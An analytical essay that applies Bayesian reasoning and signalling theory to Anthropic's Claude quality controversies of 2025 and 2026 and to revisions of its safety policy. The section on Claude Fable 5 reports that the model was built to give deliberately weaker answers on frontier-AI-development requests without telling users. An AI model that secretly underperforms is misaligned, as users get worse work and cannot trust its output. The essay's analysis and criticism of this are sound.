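In late August, Anthropic admitted that an update to the software that runs its models had made Opus 4.1, its flagship, worse for about two and a half days. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) reproduces the notice. On 9 September, the company announced two more bugs and added that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand", according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) read this as a reply to users who accused the company of making its models worse to save money.

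Anthropic's explanation didn't satisfy everyone. A customer's angry blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), pointed out that the weeks of degraded quality overlapped with new usage limits on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The post added, "Users don't experience intent; we experience results."

On 17 September the company published a post-mortem, a technical account of what went wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes these bugs:

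- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A change on 29 August to how the system shared out traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour the figure reached 16%. Users who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there, so some had a terrible week while others noticed nothing.
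- From 25 August, a wrong setting made several models occasionally pick absurd words. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.
- Also in late August, new code exposed a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, which could make a model overlook the most probable next word. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5, its small, cheap model, and suspected it in two others.

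Anthropic wrote that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone".

### The calculation

The multiplication that gave the odds of rain from the wet sidewalk is Bayes' rule in its odds form. For two explanations, A and B, and some evidence, E, it reads:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

P(A | E) is the probability of A given the evidence, and P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if A is true. With more than two explanations, the easiest method is to multiply each explanation's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then divide each result by their total so that the results add up to 1.

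The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. The three explanations are that Anthropic deliberately cut quality to save computing power, that unintended faults lowered quality, and that quality did not change.

| | Deliberate cut | Unintended faults | No real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Complaints that last for weeks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Uneven effects across models | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
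| A denial | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| A detailed post-mortem | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Complaints are likely if Claude got worse for any reason, but users of a popular product sometimes complain for weeks when nothing has changed. Uneven effects are most likely if faults were the cause. A company trying to save money would start with its most expensive models and have little reason to change Haiku, though it might test the cut on some customers first, so the figure is 0.2 rather than zero. A detailed post-mortem is natural for a company that found bugs, risky for one that is hiding something, and very odd for one where nothing happened.

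The first step multiplies the priors by the figures for complaints, which gives 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08, 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. These add up to 0.44, so the probability of a deliberate cut is now 0.08 / 0.44, or about 18%. The remaining steps work the same way:

| After counting | Products | Deliberate cut | Unintended faults | No real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 0.08, 0.24, 0.12 | 18.2% | 54.5% | 27.3% |
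| Uneven effects | 0.016, 0.144, 0.036 | 8.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% |
| Denial | 0.0144, 0.1368, 0.0324 | 7.8% | 74.5% | 17.6% |
| Post-mortem | 0.00072, 0.0684, 0.000648 | 1.0% | 98.0% | 0.9% |

So the calculation ends at about 1% for a deliberate cut, 98% for unintended faults and 1% for no real change.

The denial barely changes the odds because Anthropic would almost certainly have issued one in any case. Assuming a 90% chance of a denial after a deliberate cut and a 95% chance after unintended faults, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95. Silence would have been more informative, since it is twice as likely after a deliberate cut (10%) as after unintended faults (5%) and would therefore have doubled the odds of a deliberate cut.

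### Changing the numbers

A reader who trusts Anthropic less might start with a prior of 0.40 for a deliberate cut and 0.30 for each of the other two explanations. The same evidence then lowers the probability of a deliberate cut to 4%. Together, the four items favour unintended faults over a deliberate cut by about 32 to 1, which outweighs a moderately suspicious prior.

Most of that 32 comes from the post-mortem, so it matters whether 0.05 is a fair probability that a guilty company would publish one like it. Inventing the post-mortem would have been hard, because Anthropic printed code, described a reproducible bug that it had taken to the compiler's engineers, and employed many people who could have contradicted a false account. But a guilty company could look for real bugs, which any large system has, and publish those without mentioning the cut. If the probability is 0.3 instead, the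 original 1% becomes 6%. Someone who accepts both the higher prior and this higher figure ends up at 20%.

These two readers should therefore discuss how easily a company could publish real bugs as a cover, rather than argue about Anthropic's character in general. The post-mortem is strong evidence that the bugs existed and weaker evidence that they alone caused the complaints. The readers could also check whether the complaints died down after Anthropic fixed the bugs. If they continued at the same rate, a second cause would be more likely.

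The second and third bugs both involved shortcuts that Anthropic used to make its models run faster, so a wish to save computing power did play some part. But that doesn't show that Anthropic wanted worse answers or knowingly accepted them. When its engineers found that one shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, they replaced it with an exact method that was slightly less efficient. A company that had lowered quality on purpose would have had less reason to make that change.

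### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation counts the complaints as a single item, although many people complained. If an analyst treated three of the complaints as independent evidence, the products after the first step would be 0.10 × 0.8³ = 0.0512, 0.30 × 0.8³ = 0.1536 and 0.60 × 0.2³ = 0.0048. The probability of no real change at that step would fall from 27% to 2%.

That would be correct only if the three users had noticed the problem separately, but they read the same forums. Someone who has just read that Claude is getting dumber will blame it for a mistake they would have shrugged off a week earlier, and may then post about it too.

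The calculation should use the probability of the second complaint given both the explanation and the first complaint. This might be 0.7 instead of 0.2 if nothing had changed, and 0.9 if Claude really was worse. A second complaint of this kind lowers the probability of no real change only from 27% to 23%.

Reports of specific symptoms are less likely to be prompted by other people's complaints. A user influenced by the general mood will say that Claude has become lazy or stupid, but that mood won't give anyone the idea that a Thai word appeared in an English answer. Two such reports from people who had never heard of the problem would be nearly independent, and stronger evidence than a hundred posts about laziness.

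The worked example has a milder form of the same problem. Outsiders know about the uneven effects partly from the post-mortem, so these two items overlap. Leaving out the uneven effects raises the probability of a deliberate cut from 1% to 3%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The same check is useful for any item whose independence is in doubt.

### April 2026 and the catch-all explanation

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mostly in Claude Code. VentureBeat reports that some called it "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, covered 234,760 of Claude's actions. It found that Claude had gone from reading files before changing them to changing them straight away.

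The suspected motive was again a shortage of computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had suffered outages, tightened limits at peak hours and trained a larger model, Mythos, that would cost more to run. A company spokesperson said Anthropic didn't degrade its models to cope with demand.

Anyone who reused the 2025 list of explanations, and knew how that case had turned out, would have expected more bugs. On 23 April the company published a second post-mortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which gave these causes:

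| Change | Dates | Deliberate? | Effect on quality that Anthropic expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes | Slightly worse |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | One deletion was, but a bug repeated it on every turn | No harm |
| Strict word limits on Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | Yes | None, after weeks of tests |

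Reasoning effort controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. More thinking usually gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Anthropic said it lowered the default because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen appeared frozen. Its own tests had shown that Claude was slightly less intelligent at medium effort.

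The first of these causes doesn't fit the 2025 list. Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed and told users about it in a message inside the product. That was not an accident or, at least on Anthropic's account, a secret cut to save computing power. The true explanation was missing from the list, so multiplying the probabilities, however carefully, could not make it more likely.

The remedy is to include a catch-all explanation, which stands for everything the analyst hasn't thought of. Suppose that in March 2026 an analyst had given it a prior of 5% and divided the other 95% among the three explanations from 2025. The analyst then learns that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, discussed the effort setting publicly on 6 March and told people how to change it. A company making a secret cut would hardly do that, and neither a bug nor users' imagination would lead to it. Let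 the probability of the post be 0.01 under each of the three listed explanations and 0.2 under something else. These figures are also illustrative:

- something else: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0100
- the three listed explanations together: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095

The probability of the catch-all explanation rises from 5% to 51%. Without the catch-all, the post would not have changed any of the probabilities, because it was equally surprising under every other explanation. Evidence that none of the listed explanations predicts is usually a sign that the list is incomplete.

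A catch-all is weak because nobody can say how probable the evidence is under an explanation nobody has thought of. The 0.2 is little more than a guess, and someone who dislikes a conclusion can always attribute the evidence to "something else". When the catch-all's probability grows, the analyst should therefore look for a specific explanation to separate from it, such as "a deliberate trade of quality for speed", and work out what that explanation predicts.

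Mixed causes are another reason the old list failed. The spring complaints came from two deliberate changes and a bug, which affected different users at different times, so "was it deliberate?" had no single answer. Asking about each change separately is better.

#### Was speed the real reason?

A lower default saves both time and computing power, so either the stated reason or the suspected one could explain the change. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied any connection to a shortage of computing power or to Mythos. Critics were unconvinced. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a commenter suspects that the company deleted old reasoning from idle sessions to cut costs, and that "latency" (delay) was "a convenient excuse".

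Complaints from February about frozen screens would support Anthropic's account, since users had no reason to invent them for the company's benefit. An internal estimate of the savings from medium effort would support the critics. The reversal on 7 April slightly favours Anthropic, because a company that had cut quality to survive a shortage would have found it hard to undo the cut while the shortage lasted. But Anthropic might also have reversed the change because it was losing too many customers. Both motives may have been real, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

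Reports that Anthropic acted in secret are partly wrong. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says that the company "silently degraded Claude Code for seven weeks". Anthropic did take about seven weeks to explain the whole problem, but it had announced the lower effort setting in the product, and Cherny had discussed it in public. At worst, Anthropic announced that change poorly. Many users evidently missed the message, and Nolan reports that some paying customers of Anthropic's desktop products couldn't change the setting even if they knew about it.

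Laurenzo's analysis dates the start of the decline to late February, before the first change the post-mortem describes. Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of her data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning and she mistook this for a drop in reasoning. That could explain the fall in visible reasoning, but not why Claude read fewer files before editing them. The catch-all explanation for this case should therefore keep a probability above zero.

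The April post-mortem also restated the earlier denial as "We never intentionally degrade our models." If "models" means the underlying software, which Anthropic hadn't changed, the statement is consistent with the rest of the post. But a customer who was getting worse answers because of a setting Anthropic knew made the model less intelligent could reasonably feel misled by the statement.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Fable 5

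Less than seven weeks later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it really had designed to give some people worse answers without telling them. If the model detected a request about building the most advanced language models, such as how to set up the training hardware, it would still answer, but less well. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called this "secret sabotage", and that other researchers were just as angry.

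Whether the limits were secret depends on what Anthropic published, where and on which day:

| Date in 2026 | Where | What readers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk Report | Anthropic worried about helping other developers build dangerous AI without adequate safeguards |
| 9 June | Launch post | Fable 5 would hand over requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to a weaker model, and tell the user |
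| 9 June | System card of 319 pages | Fable 5 would also limit its help with frontier AI development, and users would not see this happen |
| By 11 June | Statements to the press and on X | Anthropic apologised and promised to make these limits visible |
| 11 June | Revised system card | Such requests now visibly went to a weaker model |

Distillation here means using one model's answers to train another, and a system card is the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Willison (2026) quotes the original card's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The card also listed the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings.

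So Anthropic disclosed the policy on the day of release but concealed each use of it. The claim that "Anthropic secretly limited Claude" is therefore true only of the individual answers, not of the policy. The launch post makes the company look worse. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". The promise covered only the three subjects named in the post, but few readers would have guessed that there was a fourth for which users would not be notified. Launch reports, including Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and The Decoder's, listed the same three subjects.

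The cover of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still bears the date 9 June, but the text now describes the visible limits that replaced the original ones. Someone reading it today who skips the list of changes at the front might wrongly conclude that the critics had made the whole thing up. The original wording survives because Willison and Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, quoted it at length. When a dispute is about what a company had disclosed, an analyst needs the version that was public at the time.

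#### Protecting the world or protecting a lead?

Lambert called the hidden limits "market entrenchment tactics". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. The rival explanation is that Anthropic was trying to avoid speeding up developers whose safeguards were weaker than its own.

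Howard's point would be strong evidence if Anthropic had claimed that it wanted to slow everyone down equally. Its stated concern was mainly with other developers that might lack its safeguards, and a company that believed this would also exempt itself. The Risk Report shows that Anthropic had written about the concern in February, four months before the release, but it was already competing with the same developers then. Most of this evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it will leave people's views roughly unchanged. It would be more informative to know whether Anthropic offered full access to AI researchers who had good safeguards and posed no commercial threat.

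The hiding is a little easier to explain. According to Anthropic's posts on X, which Willison reproduces, a visible limit takes longer to build because it has to withstand people testing it for a way round. Hidden limits could be narrower and let the company release Fable 5 sooner. Lambert had asked why the company didn't use a visible filter, as it did for biology. Anthropic kept the limits but promised to make them visible within days, which suggests that a visible filter was possible all along, though the company warned that more harmless requests might now trigger it.

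### Where priors come from

Some of the prior should come from incentives. Giving cheaper answers always saves any AI company money, so the incentive alone can't explain why Claude would get worse in one particular month. Unusual pressure is more informative. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the rental price of AI chips had risen by 48% and that access to Anthropic's models was failing about 1% of the time, far more often than normal for cloud services.

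Anthropic also had incentives not to cheat. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled within months to a rate of $30 billion a year, largely because of programmers who could switch to a competitor. Anthropic also markets itself as the honest AI company, so it would suffer more than most companies if users caught it cheating.

An incentive should count only once. Someone who raises the prior for a deliberate cut because chips are scarce can't then count the scarcity again as evidence. The same applies to the complaints, which have often already raised people's priors by the time they count them as evidence.

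The other main source is the track record of the company and of similar companies. In 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 dumber, and OpenAI denied making significant changes. When Anthropic investigated problems with Claude, it found bugs in 2025 and a mixture of bugs and its own decisions in 2026. None of these episodes was confirmed as a case of a company secretly lowering quality to save computing power. But a successful secret cut would never appear in the record, and Anthropic was investigating itself in both Claude cases. This record justifies a fairly low prior, perhaps the 10% used above, but not one close to zero.

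With Fable 5, Anthropic showed that it will weaken answers without telling the person who asked, at least for reasons it connects with safety. That should also raise later priors, considerably for another hidden limit of this kind but only slightly for a secret cut to save money. Anthropic did describe the hidden limits in a public document, though, so the latest system card is the first place to check for a suspected new one.

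### Hanlon's razor

Many people get their priors about blame from Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) ask whether this is good advice. They take "malice" to include unwarranted self-interest, and "stupidity" to include bad information and lapses of attention. On this reading, a secret cut to save money would count as malice and a server misconfiguration as stupidity.

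The case for the razor is that people are too quick to see bad motives. Reeder and colleagues (2005), cited by Ballantyne and Ditto, found that people attribute self-interest to those who disagree with them, especially on issues they care about. Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) found that people expect others to act on the worst motive they have. Claude's users knew that Anthropic wanted to save money. If they reasoned like the participants in these studies, they overestimated how much this motive explained the bad answers.

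Ballantyne and Ditto argue that nobody has shown that stupidity causes more errors than malice in general, so Hanlon's razor will improve some judgments and make others worse. They add that a guilty party who expects others to follow the razor can exploit it with the rule "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." For example, a company that wanted to hide a deliberate cut could call it a bug.

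Under Hanlon's razor, one should never attribute to malice what stupidity can adequately explain. A prior that favors error over malice is reasonable, and strong evidence can overcome it. But applying "never" as a strict rule would clear a company whenever a blunder is a possible explanation, even if a deliberate act would explain the evidence far better.

Hanlon's razor is weakest when the accused gains from the error. Suppose that half of a company's honest mistakes save it money, while almost all of its deliberate cuts do. Learning that a particular change saved money then gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 / 0.5, or 2, in favour of a deliberate cut. Doubling the odds matters if they were close to even, but it can't make a very unlikely accusation probable. A long run of profitable apparent mistakes would raise the odds much more, if they were independent.

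Errors that mostly favour a developer may not be deliberate, because companies look harder for some mistakes than for others. Suppose an honest developer makes ten mistakes that raise its costs and ten that lower them. A sudden rise in costs sets off alarms, so its engineers quickly find nine of the first ten, but they find only three of the others. Outsiders later discover the eight that remain, see that seven saved the company money, and naturally suspect that they were planned. But if seven in eight lasting honest mistakes are profitable, then even if deliberate ones always are, the likelihood ratio for each profitable error is only about 1.1. The pattern is better evidence that the company neglects errors in its own favour, which customers can fairly hold against it.

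What an error saved helps show whether it was a planned economy measure. Putting Thai words into English answers saved Anthropic nothing. The March 2026 bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which might seem to save computing power, but it also stopped the system from reusing work it had already done, and Anthropic believes this made users reach their limits faster. A planned measure would probably have worked better. The lower effort setting did save computing power, and it lasted 34 days, compared with 15 for the bug and 4 for the word limits.

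How a company responds to an error is often more informative than the error. Companies usually correct honest mistakes even when doing so is a burden, but find reasons to delay if they wanted the result. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting and gave all subscribers a fresh usage allowance, which used scarce computing power. But it restored the setting only after a month of complaints, having first tried to make the option easier to find. This looks more like a company that believed in its decision and was slow to admit that customers disagreed than like malice or stupidity.

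## Judging promises, policies and public statements

In 2025, Anthropic denied that it had degraded Claude to save computing power. The denial was weak evidence, because a company that had done so would have denied it too. Most public statements by AI developers have the same weakness. Companies know that customers, investors and legislators are listening when they promise caution, publish safety policies and call for regulation. How much such a statement reveals about a company's intentions depends on how much a company that didn't mean it would lose by making it.

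### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. A costly signal is an act that would demand too much of someone who lacked the intention it conveys. In the classic example, from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability only because less able workers would find it too hard to get one.

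Suppose that a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to any AI developer, so a careful company and a careless one both want it. The figures are invented:

| What the company does | Cost to the careful company | Cost to the careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a blog post about its commitment to safety | $0 | $0 |
| Spends $40 million advertising that commitment | $40 million | $40 million |
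| Admits outside evaluators and lets them publish what they find | $10 million | $70 million |

The evaluators use up $10 million of staff time at either company. At the careless one, they also have a 60% chance of finding something that costs it $100 million, which adds $60 million on average. The careless company therefore comes out ahead if it publishes the post or buys the advertisements, but loses $20 million if it admits evaluators. An act separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if

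cost to the sincere < value of being believed < cost to the insincere.

The advertisements are expensive, but they fail this test because they cost both companies the same. A signal can also stop working when the reputation it earns becomes more valuable. If an approaching share sale made the reputation worth $80 million, the careless company would gain $10 million on average by letting the evaluators in and hoping they missed the problem.

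Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that it conveys more when the speaker's interests are closer to the listener's. Customers can believe a developer that tells them when its service will be down for maintenance, but they have less reason to believe its account of its own motives.

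### What an insincere company would pay

An insincere company can publish a blog post about safety with little effort or risk. The law adds a little risk, because shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter the careless company in the example. It is also hard to use these laws against a company that merely says it is concerned.

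A safety policy is a stronger commitment, because staff plan their work around it and outsiders can compare it with what the company does. But if the company can rewrite the policy before it becomes inconvenient, a promise about the distant future still commits it to little. Anthropic's website (Anthropic (2026)) lists four amended versions of its policy after the major revision of February 2026, the latest from July. The company's board must approve changes and consult an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but nobody outside Anthropic can veto them.

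Obeying a legal duty is weak evidence of a company's intentions, since an insincere company will also obey to avoid the penalty. The duty does make the company's behaviour more predictable, which may matter more to the public than its motives. Supporting a strict law before it passes is better evidence of sincerity, provided the law would hurt the company. According to ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026), OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that would largely shield it from liability, which any AI company might do whatever its intentions.

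Lobbying against a bill is usually better evidence than a speech of what a company wants, because the company spends money on it and often embarrasses itself. But lobbying doesn't show why the company opposes the bill. A developer that fears catastrophe might oppose a safety bill because it is badly written, so the analyst should check whether the developer proposed a better one.

Outside evaluators are the most convincing of these signals if they can publish bad news without the company's permission. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), external reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the policy requires a review only if a model could compress two years of AI progress into one and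 the public version of the company's risk report leaves out important information. A careless company could safely promise a review that it didn't expect to face for years. Anthropic says it is already running trial reviews, which are better evidence than the promise.

### What a broken promise can show

Suppose a friend promises to help you move house on Saturday and doesn't turn up. He may never have meant to come and said yes to end the conversation. He may have meant to come but then broken his leg on Friday, or decided on Saturday morning to go to the beach instead. Or he may only have said that he would try, and you heard a promise. In every case you had to move without his help, but he lied to you only if he never meant to come.

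The same explanations apply to a company:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The promise was insincere | Plans or budgets from the time that assume the company will break it; no attempt to keep it |
| The company changed its mind | Real effort at first, then an internal argument about whether the promise was wise |
| Circumstances changed | A later event that the company had no reason to expect and that made the promise much harder to keep |
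| The promise was never firm | Exceptions in the original text, and staff who pointed them out when people treated the promise as firm |

California's courts have drawn the same distinctions. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a man said that a company had lured him from New York to Los Angeles with false promises of job security. The state supreme court held that a promise "necessarily implies the intention to perform", so someone who promises without that intention has misstated a fact about his own mind, which can be fraud. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the same court held that a broken promise isn't enough to prove that the intention was missing. It required further evidence, for example that the promisor was insolvent, repudiated the promise almost at once, never tried to keep it, or kept giving assurances after it was clear that he wouldn't.

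Under this rule, Greg Brockman was too hard on himself when he wrote in 2017 that a commitment to OpenAI's nonprofit would have been "a lie" if the company converted three months later. It would have been a lie only if he did not intend to keep the commitment when he made it.

AI companies repeat their commitments in policies, testimony and interviews, so continued assurances are especially useful evidence about them. A promise that was sincere in 2023 is insincere by 2025 if the company has decided to drop it but keeps repeating it.

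### Anthropic's revised safety policy

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) became the first AI developer to publish a policy of this kind. It promised to stop training more powerful models, or to delay their release, if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. In February 2026, it withdrew that promise. The texts changed in stages:

| | September 2023 | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
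| If safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures, pause the training of equally strong models, and withdraw the model if nothing else works | No general promise to pause |
| If competitors are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic promises less on its own and recommends the rest to the whole industry |
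| Protecting models from theft by foreign states | Left for later | A requirement once models can dramatically speed up AI research | A recommendation to the industry |
| Reporting on risk | Test results, where possible | Summaries of safety reports when it releases a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises delays in two situations. If it has a model that could dramatically speed up research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that the model won't cause a catastrophe. It will also hold back if it can't yet make such an argument but has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen. It writes of its broader recommendations to the industry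 that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI, who compared the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy for *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), point out that the company kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about what it would do later. They also note that under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strict safeguards and might relax them if competitors did less. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will tighten them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

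#### Had circumstances changed?

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

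Competition is the weakest of these as a change in circumstances, because Anthropic had already considered it in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic said that dangerous models at other companies would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The 2026 policy argues almost the opposite, that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the least careful to set the pace, but it also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore acting on a forecast about competitors, and it could have made much the same forecast in 2023.

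The political climate did change, and so did the company's knowledge of how hard its tests were to interpret. The argument from impossibility is harder to assess. Anthropic's example is SL5, a security standard that the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible" to meet, but Williams and Freund say that Anthropic moved a lower standard, SL4, into its recommendations. The example is relevant because the old policy had warned that a standard stricter than SL4 might prove necessary, but it doesn't show that the company couldn't have kept the requirement it had written down.

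Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the revision was mainly about "learning from design flaws". He thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. He helped devise this type of policy in 2023 but joined Anthropic full-time only in 2025, so his opinion in 2023 is weak evidence of what the company's leaders intended then. He is also married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial interest in the company.

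#### Was the promise ever firm?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and a footnote added in 2024 allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor moved ahead without similar safeguards. The March 2025 version still contains the footnote (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)), so anyone who had read it should not have been very surprised in 2026.

But Anthropic had also encouraged people to take the promise seriously. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's plans for AI safety, said that the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature. The first version of the policy said that most updates would probably be "incremental". When someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a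 safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, writes in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. Habryka's memory of private conversations would be weak evidence alone, but the British statement and Hubinger's comments support it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. His words can be read that way, but few people would tell a worried critic that a commitment is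 clear if they thought the company might drop it when it mattered.

Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. This seems right. It is unfair to say that Anthropic hid the exception, since the footnote disclosed it, but the company benefited when readers overlooked it.

#### Was it insincere from the start?

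Anthropic tried to keep its promises. In May 2025, it activated the safeguards that its policy called ASL-3, which include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky describes years of work by many teams, and says those teams would not have made the models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. If Anthropic had published the policy purely for show, it would have done less.

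However, this evidence mostly concerns the part of the promise that was easier to keep. Anthropic says that it achieved ASL-3 at reasonable cost, so it never had to choose between its commitment to pause and its business. The 2023 policy also said that the company would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Budgets or contracts from that period that allowed for a pause would be much better evidence that its leaders were sincere about the commitment.

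Critics can point out that Anthropic weakened earlier promises when they were about to fall due. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to define tests for the next level, ASL-4, before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. According to the change log in the 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped that commitment in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3. In May it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Around that time, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

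The timing looks bad, but engineers also tend to discover a standard's flaws when they first have to apply it. Anthropic's reasons were that dangerous abilities didn't fall neatly into levels, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risks the standard was meant to address. One could test whether convenience or learning better explains revisions made at such moments by checking whether any made a requirement stricter. If nearly all loosened it, learning would be a poor explanation.

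Overall, the evidence best supports the view that Anthropic changed its mind about a promise it had let people think was firmer than it was. There is little evidence that the promise was insincere in 2023. A more serious question is when the leadership decided that it wouldn't pause alone. The March 2025 version still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky says he wishes the change had come "a lot faster", which suggests that some people at Anthropic had wanted it for a while. If the leaders had decided by the spring of 2025, the company spent almost a year giving assurances it no longer meant. Dated drafts or board minutes could settle when they decided.

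Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promise, but gives it credit for saying so in advance instead of quietly changing the policy just before a release. The early announcement is modest evidence of honesty, since it brought bad headlines that a deceitful company could have postponed. But Karnofsky says the old policy was causing problems every day, so acting early also had benefits. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, so the promise to pause may have made its safety reports less reliable.

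#### A delay after the promise had gone

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Giving up six weeks of sales in such a competitive market looks like a costly signal, but Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

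The jump doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing. Investors may have been reacting to the news that a powerful model was nearly ready, and the executives had to decide before knowing how the market would respond. But if they expected investors to approve, a company that cared little about safety might have done the same. Nolan also notes that the AI safety community had been criticising Anthropic heavily, so the company had reason to repair its reputation.

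Mowshowitz wrote in April that Anthropic would now release its models almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit his mistake if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. A six-week pause is probably too short to count. A long extension of the pause in January, while competitors released new models, would be much stronger evidence against his claim.

### Did Anthropic call for a slowdown?

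In June 2026, Anthropic published a post called "When AI builds itself", which warned about AI that designs its own successors. News outlets around the world reported that the company was urging a global pause on AI development. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, objected that Anthropic had not urged one.

ControlAI was right about that. The headlines were based on a statement that "it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing development, which is different from calling for a slowdown or pause. ControlAI also claimed that the vagueness was deliberate, meant to please both people who fear AI and people who want more of it without committing the company to anything. The evidence for this claim about purpose is much weaker.

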